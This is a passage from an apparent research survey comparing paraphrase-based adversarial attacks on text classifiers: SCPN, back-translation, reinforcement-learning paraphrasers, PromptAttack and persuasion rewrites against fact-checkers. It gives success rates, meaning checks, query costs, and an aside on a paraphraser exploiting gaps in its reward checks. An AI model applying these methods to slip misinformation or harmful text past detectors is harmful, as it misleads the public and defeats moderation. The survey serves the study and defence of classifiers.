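In back-translation, one model translates an English sentence into, say, Czech, and another translates it back into English. The result usually says roughly the same thing in slightly different words. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) used back-translation as a baseline. In one film review, an actor's "frailty" came back as "weakness" and "ruthlessness" as "recklessness", and a sentiment classifier that had judged the original correctly misclassified the new version.

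Back-translation changes words more than sentence structure. Iyyer and colleagues wanted to change the structure too, so they built the syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), which rewords a sentence to fit a structure that the user chooses. They built it in four steps:

1. They took more than 50 million sentence pairs from an existing collection. Each pair consists of an English sentence and a back-translation of its Czech counterpart.
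2. They ran a parser, a program that breaks a sentence into nested phrases and returns them as a tree.
3. They trained a network to produce one sentence of a pair from the other sentence plus the tree of the sentence it had to write. The network thereby learned to follow a given tree.
4. They trained another network to expand a template, which is the top two levels of a tree, into a full tree. The template for "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

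To reword a text, the user picks a template, one network expands it, and a second network writes the sentence. A template that opens with a prepositional phrase turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The meaning stayed the same, but the classifier's label changed. Other templates don't suit the sentence, and one turned a remark that someone seems to be an excellent burglar into a request for a good burglar. The researchers therefore filtered out paraphrases that shared too few word sequences with the original or had an embedding similarity below 0.7.

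Crowd workers rated 100 filtered paraphrases from each system. They judged 62.3% of SCPN's outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% to be ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not to be paraphrases. The figures for back-translation were 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%. Controlling the structure therefore reduced quality only slightly, but nearly one output in five had lost the meaning before anyone selected outputs that fooled a classifier.

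The classifiers under attack were bidirectional LSTMs, which predate BERT and read a sentence word by word in both directions. One classified film reviews by sentiment, and the other judged entailment between short, simple sentences. Each attack had ten paraphrases per text, and a text counted as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. SCPN broke 41.8% of the film reviews and 33.8% of the entailment examples, compared with 20.2% and 20.4% for back-translation.

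These are shares of all held-out texts. Dividing them by the classifiers' test accuracy (83.1% and 82.1%) approximates the usual attack success rate, which is about 50% and 41% for SCPN and about 24% and 25% for back-translation.

Workers then labelled 100 adversarial examples from each system. On film reviews, they gave the original label to 77.1% of SCPN's examples and 68.1% of back-translation's. On entailment, the figures were 77.7% and 81.0%. These samples are too small to show which system keeps the label more often. If the workers agreed with the original labels on 88.78% of unaltered reviews, as the readers in *How do humans perceive adversarial text* did, then by the formula in the previous section, the true label had changed in about 15% of SCPN's successes on film reviews.

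### Training a paraphraser against its victim

Unlike SCPN and back-translation, TPRL (targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning) learns from the classifier it attacks. Kassem and Saad presented it in 2024 at EACL, a conference on language processing. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it more often produces outputs that earn a high score, called the reward.

The researchers started with FLAN-T5, a general text-to-text model from Google. They merged seven collections of paraphrases into 560,550 pairs, filtered them down to 96,073 varied ones and trained the model to paraphrase. They then trained it further with a reward that gives equal weight to confusing the victim and to keeping the meaning:

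$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - p(y \mid x')\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MI}(x, x')$$

Here *p*(*y* | *x′*) is the probability that the victim classifier assigns to the true label after rewording, and MI is the mutual-entailment score described earlier. A further penalty discourages the model from differing much from the original paraphraser, which helps keep the sentences coherent.

Because the reward is a sum, a high score on one half can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose a faithful paraphrase has an MI of 0.9 but the victim's confidence in the right label is still 80%. Its reward is 0.55. A version that drops half the sentence, with an MI of 0.5, and cuts the victim's confidence to 10% gets 0.70. A faithful paraphrase that cut confidence to 10% would get 0.90, but when the model can't find one, it gets a higher reward for changing the meaning. Kassem and Saad list the reliance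 on a single combined score as a limitation.

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) instead makes preserving meaning a condition for any reward. A paraphrase that passes every check gets a higher reward the further it lowers the victim classifier's confidence, and one that fails any check gets none. An entailment model must find no contradiction with the original, the embedding similarity must be at least 0.8, and another model must judge the sentence acceptable English. The researchers added two more rules, on length and on opening or closing with phrases such as "however", after the paraphrasing model exploited gaps in the first three.

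One paper lists the changes its T5 paraphraser made during training to a review saying that the film *Safe Conduct* "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The model cut the review down to the title, appended a telephone number, padded the end with repeated "and"s and, in one version, changed the text to say that the film hit the bull's-eye.

Training made this paraphraser much better at fooling the classifier. On financial news, with 48 tries per text, the original paraphraser succeeded on 11.3% to 21.4% of texts, depending on the generation method, and the best trained version succeeded on 88.1% (the figure in the paper's tables; its prose gives 82.0%). People judged that 59% of the trained model's successful rewrites kept the true label, compared with all of the original's. Multiplying the rates gives about 52% for the trained model and at most 21% for the original, so training still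 helped, but by much less than the raw rates suggest.

TPRL's results are harder to interpret because Kassem and Saad report the attacked classifiers' accuracy rather than an attack success rate. Five classifiers from the BERT family scored 35% to 42% on TPRL's texts, compared with 63% to 90% on texts from the same paraphraser without reinforcement learning. The classifiers also misjudged some of the original texts, so an accuracy of 35% doesn't mean a success rate of 65%. On a film-review task with five grades of sentiment, none reached 60% accuracy even before the attack.

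The sets of attacked texts also seem to differ in difficulty. The classifier RoBERTa-base scored 95.53% on SCPN's texts, higher than its accuracy on any of the five unaltered test sets.

Annotators also judged 100 film-review examples from TPRL, SCPN and StyleAdv, an attack that rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry, song lyrics or tweets. They accepted as valid 72% of TPRL's 36 examples, 51.5% of SCPN's 33 and 32.2% of StyleAdv's 31. StyleAdv had the fewest valid examples although it did the most damage, lowering accuracy more than TPRL on four of the five classifiers.

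Annotators accepted 26 of 36 examples from TPRL and 17 of 33 from SCPN, a difference that could be due to chance. It is also unclear what they judged. According to the main text, they decided whether the sentiment matched the original's, but under the printed instructions they decided whether two sentences had the same meaning, and partial equivalence was enough.

SCPN's share of valid examples was 77.1% in its own study and 51.5% in Kassem and Saad's, on reviews from the same source. One likely reason is that Kassem and Saad had SCPN produce several paraphrases and kept the one that scored highest on confusing the victim classifier and on mutual entailment. Iyyer and colleagues did not use these scores. Choosing the most confusing paraphrase tends to favour those whose true label has changed.

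### The studies side by side

The table lists these attacks alongside the language-model studies from earlier sections. The success column contains different measures because some studies report only a drop in accuracy.

| Attack | Victim | Tries per input | Meaning check | Success | Fluency evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN, Iyyer and colleagues | LSTM, film reviews | 10 | Word overlap and embedding similarity; people kept the label in 77% | About 50% | 62% of outputs rated grammatical paraphrases |
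| Back-translation through Czech, Iyyer and colleagues | Same | 10 | People kept the label in 68% | About 24% | 65% rated grammatical paraphrases |
| T5 paraphraser before reinforcement learning, *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward* | Sentiment classifier, financial news | 48 | Automatic checks; people kept the label in 100% | 11–21% | Must pass an acceptability check |
| Same paraphraser after reinforcement learning | Same | 48 | Automatic checks; people kept the label in 59% | 88% | Same check |
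| TPRL, Kassem and Saad | Five BERT-type classifiers | 10 drafts, one kept for accuracy of meaning and fluency | Mutual entailment; people accepted 72% | Accuracy of 35–42% on its texts | Classifier judged 86–87% acceptable |
| PromptAttack, paraphrase instruction with five examples, Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 itself, film reviews | 1 | BERTScore | 39% | Not measured separately |
| PromptAttack, nine edits with five examples, Xu and colleagues | Same | 9 | BERTScore and a cap on changed words | 75% | Perplexity filter had almost no effect |
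| TREPAT, whole rewordings | BERT, fact-checking | Up to 50 | None to pass; average BLEURT 0.73 | 64% of verdicts changed | Linguists split fairly evenly between TREPAT and word swaps |
| Rewriter with revised instructions, Bethany and colleagues | Three modern fact-checking pipelines | Up to 10 | Two similarity scores and a model's judgement | 20–40% | A model judged every success readable |
| Dynamic Deceptor, Sultana and colleagues | GPT-4o itself, five kinds of harmful text | Up to 8 | GPT-4o's own rating | 47–97% | Perplexity filters missed nearly all |
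| Llama 3.3, Pfründer and colleagues | ModernBERT lie detector | Up to 10 | People compared texts with a summary | 54% | Not rated by people |

The success rates can't be ranked, because SCPN's 50% comes from attacks on a 2018 network with ten tries per review, and the PromptAttack paraphrase's 39% comes from attacks on GPT-3.5 with one. We can't work out SCPN's single-try rate from its ten-try rate. The average template's rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if only one template worked on each broken review, to 50%, if all ten worked on the same reviews. PromptAttack's paraphrase rates on film reviews, 10.41% without examples and 39.18% with them, both lie within that range.

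Przybyła and colleagues had the same difficulty when they surveyed earlier attacks on misinformation detectors, because almost every experiment used a different dataset, classifier and attack.

### The closest direct comparison

None of the studies in the table tested a prompted language model and a trained paraphrase network against the same victim with the same check. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an experiment that included a prompted paraphrase and back-translation among its baselines.

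The target classifiers were RoBERTa, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, each trained to label claims as true or false. The researchers tested each one on two collections of claims, with and without the relevant evidence from Wikipedia, for a total of 12 settings. They asked Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model, for one neutral paraphrase of each claim. For back-translation, they used a small translation model to translate each claim into German and back.

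| Test | Average loss of accuracy, back-translation | Average loss of accuracy, prompted paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims (FEVER), no evidence | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Short claims (FEVER), with evidence | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| Longer claims (FEVEROUS), no evidence | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Longer claims (FEVEROUS), with evidence | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |

The prompted paraphrase did more damage than back-translation in 10 of the 12 settings, and its average loss was 2.5 points against 1.4. With 6,666 short claims, most of the differences on those are too large to be sampling noise. However, neither method's output was checked for meaning, so some of the extra damage may come from paraphrases that changed the claim. Back-translation also uses a translation model, not a trained paraphrase network, although SCPN's training data came from back-translation.

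Two other comparisons are less useful than they look. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on *Adversarial GLUE*, which includes some of SCPN's paraphrases, but its creators had chosen those because they fooled BERT-type models. TREPAT was compared with rival methods using the same victim models, query budget and scoring, but those methods replaced single words instead of using paraphrase networks.

The BODEGA benchmark would suit the missing experiment, since researchers have already tested both TREPAT and older paraphrasing methods on its tasks. The experiment would require rerunning the older attacks under TREPAT's limit of 50 queries.

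### Whether prompted models write more fluently

Fluency is the best-supported advantage of prompted models. People judged only 62% of SCPN's outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, while perplexity detectors missed 91% to 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's attack texts. Language models' tendency to choose predictable wording probably explains part of the detector result, but GPT-4o would rarely write a sentence as poor as SCPN's burglar request.

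Kassem and Saad compared older and newer generators in the same study, though none was a prompted chatbot. A classifier labeled about 50% of SCPN's sentences as acceptable English, compared with 73% to 86% for the FLAN-T5 paraphraser before reinforcement learning and 86% to 87% for TPRL. Average perplexity was 555 to 568 for SCPN, 231 to 499 for the paraphraser and 303 to 493 for TPRL.

Before attack training, the paraphraser was already far more fluent than SCPN, and its perplexity was lower than TPRL's for three of the five victim models. Starting from a large pretrained language model probably explains most of the improvement. SCPN's low score may be partly due to formatting, since the researchers had removed punctuation and capitals from every text before the attack.

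It is less clear that a prompted model writes better than a good trained paraphraser. None of these studies included a human comparison of the two, and the linguists who compared TREPAT with word swapping were almost evenly divided on which read more naturally.

### Whether prompted models flip more labels

The evidence does not show that prompted language models fool classifiers better than SCPN, an earlier paraphrase network. Leite and colleagues found that prompted paraphrasing lowered the victim classifiers' accuracy about 1.8 times as much as back-translation did. But in its own study, SCPN also beat back-translation, fooling the classifier on 2.1 times as many film reviews and 1.7 times as many entailment examples. Comparing each method with back-translation therefore gives no clear winner, and the two studies used different victim classifiers, tasks, translation models and numbers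 of tries.

What the attacker asks for and how many versions it can test seem to matter more than whether the rewriter is prompted or trained. Leite and colleagues' main experiment shows this with one rewriter. They also had Qwen 2.5 rewrite each claim with a named persuasion technique, such as an appeal to popularity or deliberately vague wording, while keeping the facts. The average losses of accuracy for RoBERTa were:

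- 2.8 points with one neutral paraphrase
- 13.6 points with one persuasion technique picked at random
- 70.6 points with whichever of 15 techniques did the most damage to each claim

When RoBERTa was given evidence along with short claims, its accuracy fell from 94.3% to 16.4% if the attacker could pick the most damaging rewording. A trained paraphraser can gain as much from repeated tries and feedback, which raised the success rate on financial news from at most 21% to 88%.

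The 70.6-point loss is probably too high. The researchers had an annotator check a sample of the persuasive claims against the evidence without seeing the originals, and kept only techniques that preserved the label more than 80% of the time. For the 15 they kept, 90.2% of the sampled claims still had the original label, 8.2% could not be verified, and 1.6% had changed from true to false or the reverse. If these failures were independent, about 79% of claims (1 − 0.902¹⁵) would have at least one version among the 15 with a changed or unverifiable label. An attacker who picks the most damaging version of each claim would often pick one of these.

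Whether the label survives rewording is most doubtful for vague wording, which was the most effective technique for getting false claims accepted. In one example, it changed "Thanksgiving" to "holiday season", and a claim that is false about Thanksgiving can be true about the holiday season. In the sample, the label still held for 28 of 30 claims reworded this way (93.3%), but the sample is small and its claims were not selected for having fooled the classifier.

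### Whether prompted models keep the meaning better

The true label survived in 77% of SCPN's successful attacks on film reviews and 59% of the trained T5 paraphraser's on financial news. There is no matching figure for whole-text rewriting by a prompted model, so there is no good evidence on whether prompted models preserve the label more often than these paraphrasers.

The 90.2% for persuasive claims is not comparable with SCPN's 77%, because the first describes rewrites before the attack and the second describes only successful attacks. Suppose a rewriter keeps the label in 90 of 100 texts. If the victim classifier errs on 9 of those 90 and also changes its answer on 9 of the 10 texts whose label changed, the attack has 18 successes, but only half are adversarial examples.

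Chat models may even be worse than earlier paraphrase networks at rewording hostile text without changing its label. The Deceptor experiments showed that they tend to soften insults. By contrast, one of TPRL's published examples, reworded by FLAN-T5, keeps the original's complaint about a "terrible wave" of immigrants. This may be because FLAN-T5 did not go through the training that makes chatbots polite. But a few examples chosen for publication don't show how often each kind of model preserves the label. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds the same hateful posts and having people relabel every rewrite that fools the classifier.

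### Training, queries and access

Prompted models have a practical advantage because the attacker does not have to train anything. One language model can reword reviews, claims and emails, and the attacker only has to change the prompt for each task. Back-translation is about as convenient, since translation models are freely available, but it gives the attacker little control over the result.

SCPN needed tens of millions of sentence pairs, a parser and two networks. Once Iyyer and colleagues had trained it, it could attack any classifier of similar sentences without further training. It needs only the classifier's label for each paraphrase, not its confidence scores. PromptAttack and Dynamic Deceptor also need only labels, though a language model needs much more computation for each text than SCPN. TREPAT does need the confidence scores.

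Reinforcement learning takes much more access to the victim classifier. TPRL requires the victim's probability for the true label on every text the paraphraser produces during training. With 6,920 film-review sentences and 30 rounds of training, that is about 208,000 queries if each sentence is used once per round. Kassem and Saad trained a separate paraphraser for each combination of classifier and dataset, and in one case the training collapsed and the paraphraser never learned to attack.

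Comparisons rarely include these training queries. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* reports that its trained model used 48 queries per film review and succeeded on 85.5% of them, while the strongest word-swapping attack averaged 976 queries and succeeded on 93.9%. The 48 excludes training, in which the victim classifier scores one paraphrase of each training text per round and another 48 to update a baseline for the reward. Someone attacking a few hundred texts would use fewer queries by swapping words. Training a model is worthwhile only when the attacker has many texts or can query a copy of the victim for free.

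A developer testing their own classifier is in that position, and can also use a trained paraphraser's output to make the classifier harder to fool. When Iyyer and colleagues added SCPN's paraphrases to the classifiers' training data, the share of broken film reviews fell from 41.8% to 31.4% and the share of broken entailment examples from 33.8% to 19.8%, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary texts. The researchers note that the improvement may apply only to the sentence structures SCPN uses. Kassem and Saad retrained their classifiers on TPRL's examples and report an average gain of about 8 points on attacked texts. The examples also improved classifiers other than the one they were made to attack, so a developer might not need to train a new attacker for every model.
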